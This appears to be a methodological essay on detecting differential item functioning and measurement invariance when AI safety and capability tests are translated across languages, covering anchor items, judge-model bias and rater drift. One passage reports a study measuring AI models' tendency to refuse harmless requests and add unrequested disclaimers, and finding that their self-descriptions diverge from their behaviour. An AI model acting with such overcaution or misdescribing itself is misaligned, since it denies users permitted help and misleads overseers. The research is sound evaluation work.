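Suppose a helpfulness item has an intercept of 2 and a loading of 1 in English. Two models with θ values of 2 and 4 should score 4 and 6. If the Hindi version has an intercept of 3 and the same loading, answers as helpful as the English ones score 5 and 7. The gap between the models is still 2 points, but the Hindi average is a point too high. If the Hindi version instead has an intercept of 2 and a loading of 0.5, the models score 3 and 4, so the gap between them appears to be half its real size.

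The full definition of invariance also requires random error to have the same distribution in every group, but evaluators can compare averages without this.

The evaluator tests whether the loadings are equal across groups by fitting the model twice, first with separate loadings for each group and then with the same loadings for all groups. If the second version fits the data much worse, the loadings differ. The evaluator then tests the intercepts in the same way. In large samples even trivial differences are statistically significant, so many researchers also look at how much the fit drops. They commonly treat a fall of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1, as a warning sign.

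The political scientist Christian Welzel and his colleagues object that invariance tests are biased against constructs on which groups differ greatly. If a group's scores cluster at one end of the scale, they vary little, and good items can appear to have weak loadings. Safety prompts can have this problem because many models refuse them almost every time. Welzel and his colleagues prefer to check whether group averages relate to other facts about the groups as theory predicts. Defenders of invariance testing reply that this check already assumes that the averages are comparable. Evaluators can partly avoid clustered scores by including prompts difficult enough that models' answers vary in every language.

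### Item response models and two kinds of DIF

The simplest item response model, often called the Rasch model, is:

P = σ(θ − b)

P is the probability of success and b is the item's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. When θ equals b, the probability of success is 50%. Success means a correct answer on a knowledge test and usually a safe response on a safety test, so a "difficult" safety prompt is one that models often fail to handle safely.

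The difference θ − b is measured in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1 logit and 88% is 2 logits.

The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a, which is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

A three-parameter version also allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain how item response models correspond to factor models in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of detection methods. Discrimination corresponds to the loading, and difficulty is related to the thresholds that replace intercepts in factor models for categorical answers.

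DIF is uniform if an item is harder in one group by the same number of logits for every test-taker. The change in percentage points still depends on the test-taker's initial chance of success. A shift of 1.5 logits lowers a 50% chance to 18%, but a 95% chance only to 81%.

With non-uniform DIF, the size of the shift depends on θ. Suppose an item's difficulty is 0 in both English and Swahili, but its discrimination is 1 in English and 0.5 in Swahili. A strong model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance of success in English and 73% in Swahili. A weak model with θ = −2 has a 12% chance in English and 27% in Swahili. The two models average 50% in each language, so comparing averages would not show the difference.

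### The Mantel–Haenszel check

The Mantel–Haenszel check needs no item response model. The evaluator sorts test-takers into bands by total score and, within each band, compares the groups' odds of success on one item. Suppose 40 models score between 60 and 70 out of 100 in English, and 30 of them succeed on the item, so the odds are 30 to 10, or 3. Another 40 results in Bengali fall in the same band, with 20 successes and 20 failures, so the odds are 1. The odds ratio is 3, or about 1.1 logits. The evaluator then combines the ratios from all the bands, and a combined ratio of 1 means the check found no DIF.

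The combined ratio can miss non-uniform DIF, because opposite differences in the high and low score bands may cancel out. Logistic regression, a closely related method, can detect it by letting the gap between groups change with the total score.

Both methods match test-takers by total score. If a third of the Bengali prompts are badly translated, a model that scores 65 in Bengali is probably better than one that scores 65 in English. A well-translated Bengali prompt will then look too easy.

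Matching can also fail when the score leaves out something the item requires. Wallin and Huang point out that an item can then show DIF even though it works identically for test-takers who match on everything relevant. For example, a prompt about computer fraud may require a model to understand technical Bengali as well as recognise harm. A total score based mostly on everyday language wouldn't match models on their understanding of technical Bengali.

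### Why fair items have to be assumed

The same models take a hypothetical five-item test in English and in a second language. The first four items are each 0.8 logits harder in the second language, and the fifth is 2.3 logits harder. The natural conclusion is that the models are generally 0.8 logits weaker in that language and that the fifth item has an additional problem.

An evaluator who reasons this way uses the first four items as anchors, meaning items assumed to work the same way in both languages. The fifth item's own shift is then 2.3 − 0.8 = 1.5 logits, which reduces the chance of success to 18% for a model that would otherwise have a 50% chance. That one item lowers the model's expected score on the test by about 6 percentage points, more than the four-point gap between countries A and B in the original example.

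But other assumptions fit the same data equally well:

| Assumption | Models' overall drop in the second language | Extra difficulty of items 1–4 | Extra difficulty of item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–4 are fair | 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Item 5 is fair | 2.3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| The models are equally able in both languages | 0 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The reason is clear from the formula for success in the second language:

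P = σ(θ − d − b − δ)

Here d is the models' overall drop and δ (delta) is the item's extra difficulty. If the evaluator adds some number to d and subtracts it from every δ, all the probabilities stay the same. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) describes the same ambiguity for a more general model. Collecting more answers doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the competing explanations give every answer the same probability.

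The evaluator therefore has to assume that some items are fair before showing that another is unfair. The evaluator can tell from the data that the fifth item is 1.5 logits out of line with the others, because that difference is the same in every row of the table, but can't tell which items are fair.

This also means that no DIF test of this kind can detect a bias shared by all the items. If every prompt in the second language begins with the same badly translated instruction, or the judge model is stricter in that language, all the items become harder together and the models appear less able. To distinguish such a bias from a real difference in ability, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test, such as bilingual raters scoring answers in both languages. With AI models, the evaluator can also rewrite the instruction and rerun the whole test, because a model, unlike a person, can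 start again with no memory of the questions.

### Finding anchors in the data

Evaluators seldom know in advance which items are fair, so they often use the data to choose anchors. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items whose true shifts are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. The median shift is 0, so a method that treats the median item as fair is correct. An evaluator who wrongly anchored on the last item would conclude that the three fair items were 0.8 logits too easy. The median works here only because most of the items are fair, and it would have been wrong if three of the five had been biased in the same direction.

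A popular alternative, called purification, starts with a provisional set of anchors, removes any that show DIF, and repeats until the set stops changing. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that the result can depend on the starting set and on the order of the steps. Ordinary significance tests also do not account for uncertainty in the choice of anchors.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran a simulation that shows how badly the search for anchors can go. They generated answers to 315 prompts in ten languages, made a known share of the prompts biased, and used their own procedure to pick 40 anchors. The table gives the share of those anchors that were in fact biased:

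| Share of all prompts biased | Anchors biased, if biases go both ways | Anchors biased, if all biases go the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

In the worst case, the procedure chose a higher share of biased anchors than random selection would have, which was about 50%. Once half the prompts had shifted together, the procedure used the shift as the baseline for that language. Translation could produce this pattern, for instance by making many harmful requests vaguer and therefore easier to answer safely.

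### Translated questions in mathematics and general knowledge

Ruchira Dhar, Qiwei Peng and Anders Søgaard applied these methods to two translated tests in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They gave 102 models the 250 arithmetic problems in MGSM in 11 languages, and gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven. This produced 568,900 answers, each marked right or wrong. They fitted one-, two- and three-parameter item response models separately for each language, and for Global MMLU also for each of six subject areas.

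As anchors they used the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank changed least from language to language. For each remaining item they estimated how much its difficulty had shifted relative to English, after allowing for the anchors:

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
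| Average size of the shift, in logits | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. For items with significant DIF, the change was about 38 points.

Swahili had the most differential item functioning (DIF) on Global MMLU, with 69.1% of tested items affected and an average shift of 2.67 logits. In the other five languages, the share of affected items ranged from 21.0% for Spanish to 26.6% for Japanese. Without Swahili, the average would fall from 31.8% to about 24%. On MGSM, Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest rate.

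The percentages exclude the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues chose for their stability. If all the anchors are fair, about 36% of all MGSM items and 24% of all Global MMLU items show DIF. The average shifts measure the size of each shift but not its direction, so random error increases them even when an item is fair. Global MMLU has larger shifts than MGSM but fewer significant ones, which suggests that its estimates are less precise.

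Surprisingly, DIF was least common in the humanities (23.5%) and most common in science, technology and mathematics (45.1%), even though MMLU's humanities questions depend on cultural knowledge far more often than its science questions. The choice of anchors may explain this. Dhar and colleagues chose anchors within each subject area, so if most humanities questions became harder in Swahili in the same way, the anchors would have become harder too, hiding the change. The results don't show whether this happened.

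Difficulty was more stable across languages than discrimination. Under the two-parameter model, the languages' rankings of MGSM items agreed at 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Noise is unlikely to explain all of the low agreement on discrimination, because discrimination estimates from two halves of the model pool had an average correlation of 0.61 within a language.

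Discrimination corresponds to the loadings on the invariance ladder, so it should be equal across groups before anyone compares difficulties. Dhar and colleagues could find no set of items with stable discrimination to serve as anchors, so they tested only difficulty for DIF. Some of the shifts they found may therefore be non-uniform.

Rankings of models were more stable across languages than individual items were. Dhar and colleagues picked half the items using difficulty estimates from one language, then used those items to rank new models in another language. The typical rank correlation with the full test was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. When they picked items with the two-parameter model instead, the Global MMLU correlation fell to 0.78. A test with many shifted items may still show which model is better, but it could not support a claim that a model is four percentage points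 worse in one country.

All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the results may not hold for the much larger models most people use. Every question was a translation from English, and four of the seven Global MMLU languages were European. Because so many public models derive from the same few originals, about 100 models provide less independent evidence than 100 people would, and the significance tests probably overstate how certain the results are.

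### What changes when the items test behaviour

MGSM and Global MMLU measure capability with questions that have correct answers. Prompts that test honesty or harmfulness have no answer key, so a rater or judge model has to score the responses. If the judge misreads polite refusals in one language, prompts that often draw such refusals will show differential item functioning (DIF) even if their translations are perfect. An error that affects all kinds of answers in that language equally will instead look like a difference in the model's behaviour between languages.

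Zhang and colleagues apply DIF methods to behaviour in the most detail. They used 315 harmful requests in ten languages and had GPT-5.2 judge whether each answer was safe. Their statistical analysis separates an AI model's overall safety from the difficulty of the prompt and the effect of the language. DIF is the effect that remains for a particular prompt in a particular language.

Two authors checked 300 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 93% and 97% of them. The sample included only 30 answers per language, and those not in English, Chinese, Thai or Bengali were read through Google Translate. Among the nine languages other than English, agreement corrected for chance was lowest in Bengali and Chinese, two of the languages that native speakers read directly. The samples are too small to show whether translation hid errors in the other languages. Three judge models disagreed slightly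 more on prompts with large DIF, but the correlation was only 0.10, so disagreement between judges explains little of the DIF. However, a bias that the judges share wouldn't show up as disagreement.

Getting enough independent test-takers is a harder problem. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers from 61 model configurations, but these came from only 16 models from five companies, most of them run at four output randomness settings, with ten answers per prompt. Estimated safety differed by only 0.04 on average between settings of the same model, compared with 0.47 between different models with similar rates of unsafe answers.

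The repeated answers are still useful, because a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, but they only measure the same 16 models more precisely. When Zhang and colleagues refitted the statistical model with one configuration per model, no model moved by more than one place in the safety ranking. They treat this as a sign that the findings are robust, but it also suggests that the other 45 configurations added little to the ranking. An evaluator should calculate uncertainty using a sample size of 16, or smaller if models from the same company behave alike.

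Standard methods failed on these data. Purification left no anchors among the prompts that varied enough to be useful, because a prompt that showed little DIF in one language often showed more in another. About 32% of the Mantel–Haenszel comparisons gave no result because some score bands contained too few test-takers or none. Zhang and colleagues instead used the 40 prompts with the least sign of DIF as anchors and allowed them small shifts.

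The list of suspect items also depended on the reference language. When each of the other languages replaced English in turn, the lists of the 100 prompts with the largest DIF typically shared about 55 entries, far more than chance would produce. Even so, an evaluator planning to act on individual items should check whether they stay on the list under several reasonable choices.

Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in DIF, though it did account for some extreme cases. One translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a request about warming one. A DIF test can flag such an item for a native speaker to check, but it can't identify the fault. Researchers then decide whether to repair, drop or keep the item.

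### When the groups are people and AI models

Researchers sometimes give AI models personality questionnaires written for people and compare the models' scores with people's. Invariance is much harder to defend when the groups are humans and machines. Sühr and colleagues argue that without evidence of invariance, such scores can't show that a model has a human trait.

Similar average scores are weak evidence that a questionnaire works the same way for humans and models. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages for the main personality traits are often near the middle. Questionnaires usually include reversed items, on which agreement lowers the score. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers "agree a little" to everything scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, so its average is 3, similar to many human averages.

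Sühr and colleagues compared loadings between people and GPT-4. For the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", the loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 when they gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times. With standardized scores, the square of the loading is the share of variation that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's.

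By this measure the item fails at the second step of the ladder, but the two figures are not fully comparable, because the human figure describes differences between people and the GPT-4 figure describes differences between repeated answers from one model. Answers from one person who took the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the human loadings either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. A closer comparison would use many different models.

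Scores can also change with the language of the questionnaire. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models 21 human questionnaires in eight languages. For 43 of the 112 traits and attitudes measured, scores in at least one other language differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a measure of how far a person's self-worth depends on God's love. Extraversion scores were 8.2% higher in Russian than in English.

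Xie and colleagues attribute these differences to the cultures reflected in each language's training text, but the items may also have changed meaning in translation. The prompt could also be a cause. It asked the models to answer as people taking a psychological test, and a model asked this in Arabic may imitate an Arabic speaker. Claiming that the models are more extraverted in Russian requires equal intercepts in the two languages, and six models are too few to test for that.

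One response is to write a questionnaire for AI models from the start, as Contreras (2026) did in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times, on behaviour such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Based on the answers, the items fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Answers within each group were highly consistent (at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect), and almost the same groups appeared in each half of the data. However, the grouping fitted the data poorly in a stricter test, with a comparative fit index of 0.65, where psychologists usually want at least 0.90.

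Contreras then compared the models' descriptions of themselves with what they did. The models answered 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers for the same five qualities. The correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings averaged 0.09 across the five qualities. Judge models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.51 on average, so the models did differ in ways that observers could recognise. Self-descriptions matched human ratings best for verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, but even that could be due to chance with only 25 models. For guardedness, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

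Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire format. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements. Either way, the items can be consistent with one another and still fail to measure behaviour. Invariance tests cannot detect this failure, because they cover only how answers to the items relate to one another. A questionnaire could pass every invariance test in ten languages and still measure only how models have learned to describe themselves.

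Checking the questionnaire against judge models might not have exposed the problem. For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. It is still a good reason to compare a judge model with human raters before using its ratings as outside evidence that a set of anchors is fair.

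## Deciding what to do with an item that fails the test

A DIF statistic gives the size of an item's shift but not its cause. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) suggests that this may be one reason researchers seldom test for invariance. The translator may have made a mistake, or the item may require local knowledge that has nothing to do with the construct. But the item may work properly and have picked up a kind of harm that exists in only one group, in which case dropping it would remove a finding.

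### Finding the cause

Researchers should check the judge model before attributing the failure to the item. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that every judge model in its experiments gave significantly different average scores in different languages. With around 9,200 scores per judge, even slight differences would be statistically significant, so this result doesn't show that the bias is large. It is still a good reason to have bilingual raters score some answers to a flagged item.

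The usual check on a translation is back-translation. A second translator, who hasn't seen the original, turns the item back into the source language, and the evaluator compares the two versions. This would catch the mistranslation that turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it. It would miss the insult in the Hindi word for "owl", because the word translates back correctly and only someone who knows Hindi would recognise the insult. It would also miss English names left in a translated prompt, which Vij and colleagues say can make safety testing less effective.

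A checklist makes the comparison more exact. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used two AI models to judge whether each translated request kept the action, the target, the constraints and the actionable details. Their acceptance rates for requests ranged from 86.5% to 100%. The paper also tested a different translator to see whether the results depended on the translator.

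Interviews with local speakers can reveal problems that survive an accurate translation. The evaluator can ask them to restate the request, say what a person would need to know to answer it, and describe what would happen if the assistant answered in full. The evaluator should mix flagged items with ordinary ones without saying which are which, because people can think of a cultural explanation for almost anything once they are told it is odd. Native speakers who helped Zhang and colleagues found that some prompts with large DIF were translated perfectly but relied on culture-specific ideas.

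Reading the models' answers can rule out other explanations. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest rate of unsafe answers in English. The models might not have understood the harmful requests in other languages. But when Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of prompts and answers, they found that the models complied in detail in English and gave short refusals in the low-resource languages. In the one model family where misunderstanding seemed possible, a judge model attributed only 2.2% of answers to it.

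An evaluator can also change one feature of an item and rerun it on the same AI models, which would be difficult with people. If a new translation removes the DIF, the old translation was the cause. If adding a sentence that explains a local institution removes it, the models lacked knowledge of that institution. If neither change removes the DIF and local speakers describe a harm that people elsewhere don't face, the item has probably captured a local form of the construct.

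### Repairing or dropping the item

Repairing the item is the best remedy for a bad translation, and often for missing knowledge too, since the prompt can supply the facts. But a repaired item is a new item, so the evaluator has to run it on every model again and repeat the DIF test.

Dropping an item takes less work, but the test then covers less of the construct. Dropping items also becomes impractical when many fail. At the rates reported in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, dropping every flagged arithmetic problem would remove about 90 of the 250 for a typical language compared with English, and more if the same set had to work for all 11 languages. The paper recommends screening items individually.

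An invented example shows why the cause matters. A test has ten prompts, each with a version for group A and a version for group B. A model passes a prompt if its answer is safe. Results from many other models have flagged two of the prompts, and this model passes both with group A and fails both with group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All ten prompts | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
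| The two flagged prompts | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| The other eight prompts | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

Suppose a translator got both flagged prompts wrong. One, the hot-wiring request, became a question about how to warm up a car, so the model gave users in B a helpful answer. The judge model worked from the English original and marked that answer unsafe. The 20-point gap then came from the translation, and 75% for each group is the fairer comparison.

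Now suppose that the translations are accurate and both prompts ask the assistant to guess a neighbour's religion from his surname. The assistant does so in both countries. In A the guess has no consequences, and local raters pass the answers. In B armed gangs attack members of one religion, so the same guess can get a man killed. An evaluator who drops these prompts will again report 75% for each group, and the developers will conclude that people in B are as safe as people in A. This case and the previous one give identical scores and could give identical DIF statistics.

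### Scoring by local keys

The surname prompts stay in the test because the scoring rule accounts for what happens in each country. This method, called scoring by local keys, uses the same prompt everywhere, but the passing answer can differ by country. For *The Waste Land*, a local key would pass an assistant that reproduces the poem in Canada and fail one that does so where the poem is still under copyright.

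Local keys take work, because people in each country have to write and check them. They can also create a new gap if one country's key is stricter. They should follow the definition of the construct, not simply local law or majority opinion. If B's government itself persecuted the religious minority, a key based on B's law might count exposing its members as good behaviour.

### Adjusting the statistical model

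Psychologists often keep a flagged item but let its parameters differ between groups, an approach called partial invariance. In the pass-or-fail model, the item gets one difficulty for A and another for B, while the remaining items keep the same difficulty in both.

The flagged item then still helps to rank models within each group, but it no longer affects the estimated gap between the groups, because its separate difficulty for each group absorbs any difference in pass rates. For comparing A with B, this has the same effect as dropping the item. In the invented test, a partial-invariance model would find no difference between the groups, whether the item's pass rates differed because of a translator's mistake or because of armed gangs.

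With more than two groups, each comparison can use different items. If two of ten prompts have their own difficulties in B and a third has its own in C, the comparison of A with B uses eight prompts, A with C uses nine, and B with C uses seven. *Comparing Methods for Adjusting Partial Invariance* (2021) notes that a correctly specified model removes bias, but that flagging the wrong items may add bias and make later estimates more variable.

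Other methods require only approximate invariance, which allows small differences between groups in every item. The best known is the alignment method of Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén. It first fits a model in which every item's parameters can differ between groups, then searches for group averages that leave most items with small differences and a few with large ones.

The earlier five-item test shows what this does. Four items were 0.8 logits harder in the second language, and the fifth was 2.3 logits harder. Alignment charges each item a penalty of roughly the square root of whatever shift remains after allowing for the models' overall drop:

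- overall drop of 0.8: √1.5 = 1.22
- overall drop of 1.1 (the plain average): 4 × √0.3 + √1.2 = 3.29

Alignment therefore chooses 0.8 and treats the fifth item as the only one that shifted. If the penalty used squared shifts instead, the total would be 2.25 for 0.8 and 1.80 for 1.1, so alignment would choose 1.1. The models' answers do not show which penalty is right. An evaluator who uses square roots assumes that a few bad items caused the difference, while one who uses squares lets every item count equally towards the average.

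Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that groups are usually comparable if no more than 20% of the parameters differ, and later accepted higher percentages. The rule doesn't depend on what the differing items are about, so the surname prompts could fall within the permitted 20%.

If too few items work the same way in both groups to put them on a common scale, the evaluator can report each group's results separately. Those results can still show which of several models does best in B, or whether a safety measure helps in both countries, but not whether the assistant is safer in A than in B.

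### Does a valid comparison require invariance?

These remedies assume that failed invariance makes groups hard to compare. Most methodologists agree, but *Non-Invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) argues that the problem is overstated. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023) defends the usual view.

The dispute is partly about what a construct is. Factor models treat it as a hidden cause of the item scores, so the items should correlate. Welzel and colleagues treat the values they study as totals of the item scores. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption, which a survey can add up even if beer drinkers don't drink wine. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values this way and don't discuss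 how it complicates validation.

A total is a natural measure of harm, because a privacy leak and bad medical advice both hurt people, whether or not the same models produce them. But its units must be comparable. If a survey counts glasses of wine and a glass is twice as large in one country, the survey will undercount drinking there. A mistranslated prompt causes the same kind of error.

The dispute also covers the earlier objection that good items can look faulty when a group's scores cluster at one end of the scale. Suppose that in one language 45% of models pass one prompt and 49% pass another. The correlation between the two prompts can be as high as 0.92. If the pass rates in another language are 95% and 99%, it can't exceed 0.44, even if both prompts mean exactly the same in the two languages. The ceiling comes from this formula, where p is the lower pass rate and q the higher:

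highest possible correlation = √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

Meuleman and colleagues reply that factor models for ordered categories can handle scores near the end of a scale. This is a good reply with enough data, but if 99 of 100 models pass a prompt, one failure is far too little to estimate a correlation from. *Against the Mainstream*, a rejoinder from Welzel's side, argues that non-invariance is an artifact of scores near the ends of the scale and offers a mathematical proof. The argument is less convincing for the shifts in difficulty in the translated mathematics and knowledge tests, because item response models already allow for the ends of the scale.

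Finally, Welzel and colleagues say that differences between individuals' answers matter less when researchers compare country averages, since random errors cancel out. Bratt tested this on questions about social and political trust, using answers from 546,954 people in 39 countries. In every survey round, countries' simple averages correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores corrected by the alignment method, so the correction made little difference to country rankings. It mattered more for some trends over time, such as political trust in Belgium, where the correlation was only 0.79. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, so running a mistranslated prompt 10,000 times would give a more precise result that is still wrong.

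Bratt's data also included a known fault. In one round, during the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust fell in those countries and recovered in the next round, probably because people give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer. Yet among the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, the alignment method flagged only 6.9% of the parameters for social trust, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. The switch probably shifted the answers to all the questions together, which a DIF test can't detect, so passing an invariance test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either.

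Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke, whom Bratt cites, argue that invariance is not a prerequisite at all. They say an average gap is still meaningful when the gap varies between items, just as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. They think researchers should remove an item only if they have evidence, beyond the statistics, that its difference is irrelevant to the construct.

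The strongest reply is that such an average depends on which items the test contains. If the invented test had four surname prompts instead of two, with the same results, the scores would be 83% and 50%, a gap of 33 points instead of 20. Robitzsch and Lüdtke respond that the items are usually fixed in advance, and that researchers can count variation between items as extra uncertainty. In the ten-prompt test, the gap is zero on eight prompts and 100 points on two, which gives a standard error of about 13 points. If the ten prompts are a random sample from a larger pool, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 26 points, however accurately the judge scored each answer.

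They agree that translations must be equivalent but disagree about how to treat accurately translated items that still function differently. A fixed, representative set of prompts with comparable scoring can be enough to measure how much harm an assistant does. To claim that the assistant is generally less inclined to refuse harmful requests in B's language, the evaluator must also separate that inclination from the peculiarities of individual prompts. In both situations, *Don't let MI be misunderstood* sensibly recommends treating non-invariance as a finding to explain rather than a ban on further analysis.

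### Keeping an item for one purpose and dropping it for another

In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) argues that a measure is valid only for a particular purpose. His main example is a 17-question depression scale. Under certain conditions, it can show that depression is more common in one region than in another. But some of its questions are about sleep, so a pill that improved sleep without affecting depression would improve the score. A trial of that pill would have to leave out the sleep questions, while a regional survey might reasonably keep them.

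Whether to keep the surname prompts also depends on what the developers want to know. If they want to know whether safety training in A's language carried over to B's, they should leave these prompts out, because the assistant gave the same answer in both countries. The other eight prompts show no loss. If they want to know how much danger the assistant creates in B, they should keep the surname prompts.

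Which mistakes matter most also depends on the purpose. Suppose one judge model catches 95% of harmful answers and correctly clears 60% of harmless ones, while another catches 60% and clears 95%. Both score 0.55 on a common measure of causal strength, which adds the two rates and subtracts 1. The first is better for a check before release, where a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. The second is better for supporting a public accusation that a company serves one country badly. Larroulet Philippi uses this kind of trade-off to argue that sometimes we can't rank two instruments by validity until we know what they are for.

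As with the definition, the evaluator should decide on the purpose, and the acceptable reasons for dropping an item, before seeing the scores, so that nobody can pick whichever purpose makes a gap disappear.

### What to report

For each comparison, readers need enough detail to undo the evaluator's choices. For the invented test, with accurate translations and harm to users as the purpose, a report could contain:

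| What to state | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Purpose and definition | Harm to people in each country, under version 2 of the severity definition |
| Flagged items and decisions | Two surname prompts, kept because local speakers described attacks on a religious minority |
| Items dropped, with reasons | None |
| Group results | A 80%, B 60% |
| Results without the flagged items | A 75%, B 75% |
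| Item weights | Equal; if surname requests make up 5% of use, A 76% and B 71% |
| Average across users | 78%, if 90% of users are in A |
| Worst group's score | B, 60% |

The weights matter because changing them can reduce the gap from 20 points to 5 even when all the answers stay the same. The average across users is also misleading by itself, since 78% is close to A's score and reveals little about B's.

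The report should also include an estimate of how much of a gap the procedure's own noise could explain. *Lost in Translation* calls this the noise floor, meaning the difference the procedure produces when the language stays the same. One way to estimate it is to reword the English prompts and score them again. If the scores for two English versions differ by 6 points, a 5-point gap between English and Hindi is weak evidence that the change of language had an effect.

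A second translation or a different test can reveal more. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that differences between languages in models' political leanings persisted under alternative wording and a second questionnaire, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular differences changed. An evaluator who has tried only one version should say so.

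Evaluators should report the worst group's score with its margin of error and the number of groups compared, because the lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck. If an assistant had a true pass rate of 80% in each of 20 countries and the evaluator ran 100 prompts in each, the lowest score would typically be about 73%. Running new prompts in the lowest-scoring country would help show whether the assistant really does worse there.

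## Telling a change in behaviour from a change in standards

Suppose raters called 20% of an assistant's answers seriously harmful in 2024 and 20% again in 2026. The assistant may have stayed the same, or it may have improved while the raters began calling milder answers seriously harmful. Raters can shift their threshold for a label without noticing, even if nobody edits its definition.

### Standards that move by themselves

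*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people widen a category when its members become rare. In the first experiment, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and called each blue or not blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group that share then fell in steps to 6%, and for the other it stayed at 50%. By the end, the first group was calling some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the second group's answers hadn't changed.

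The same thing happened with more complex judgements. In one experiment, people decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. In another, they played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, people became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

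Levari and colleagues measured the effect with a logistic regression. The coefficient describes how much more the answers changed over time in the group that saw fewer targets than in the stable group, and how that change depended on the stimulus. Zero would mean no difference:

| Task | People | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue dots | 21 | 12.5 (8.9 to 16.1) |
| Blue dots, with a warning that they would become rarer | 39 | 21.7 (17.8 to 25.8) |
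| Blue dots, third experiment: no special instruction | 91 in all | 22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
| Same experiment: told to be consistent | | 27.8 (23.7 to 31.9) |
| Same experiment: told to be consistent and offered money | | 15.3 (12.1 to 18.4) |
| Threatening faces | 48 | 4.8 (3.1 to 6.5) |
| Unethical proposals | 84 | 5.1 (3.1 to 7.1) |

Offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent people reduced the effect by about 30%. The instruction alone seems to have slightly increased the effect. The coefficients for dots, faces and proposals aren't comparable because the scales differ. Levari and colleagues tested warnings and payment only on the dots, so these experiments don't show how well a paid, forewarned rater would resist the effect when judging ethics or harm.

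Later work found that the direction of the shift depends on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had 51 people do the dot task both with and without being told after each answer whether it was right. When blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people widened the category without feedback, as before, but narrowed it with feedback. In a pilot, the shift was about 0.6 standard deviations without feedback and 1.2 in the opposite direction with it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

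Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for a target among other things, such as a weapon in a suitcase. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and the effect was larger when they got feedback after every trial. The smaller studies found the largest effects, so the true average may be lower. The paper also describes recent tests with road hazards and cancer cells in which withholding feedback removed this caution but didn't make people widen the category.

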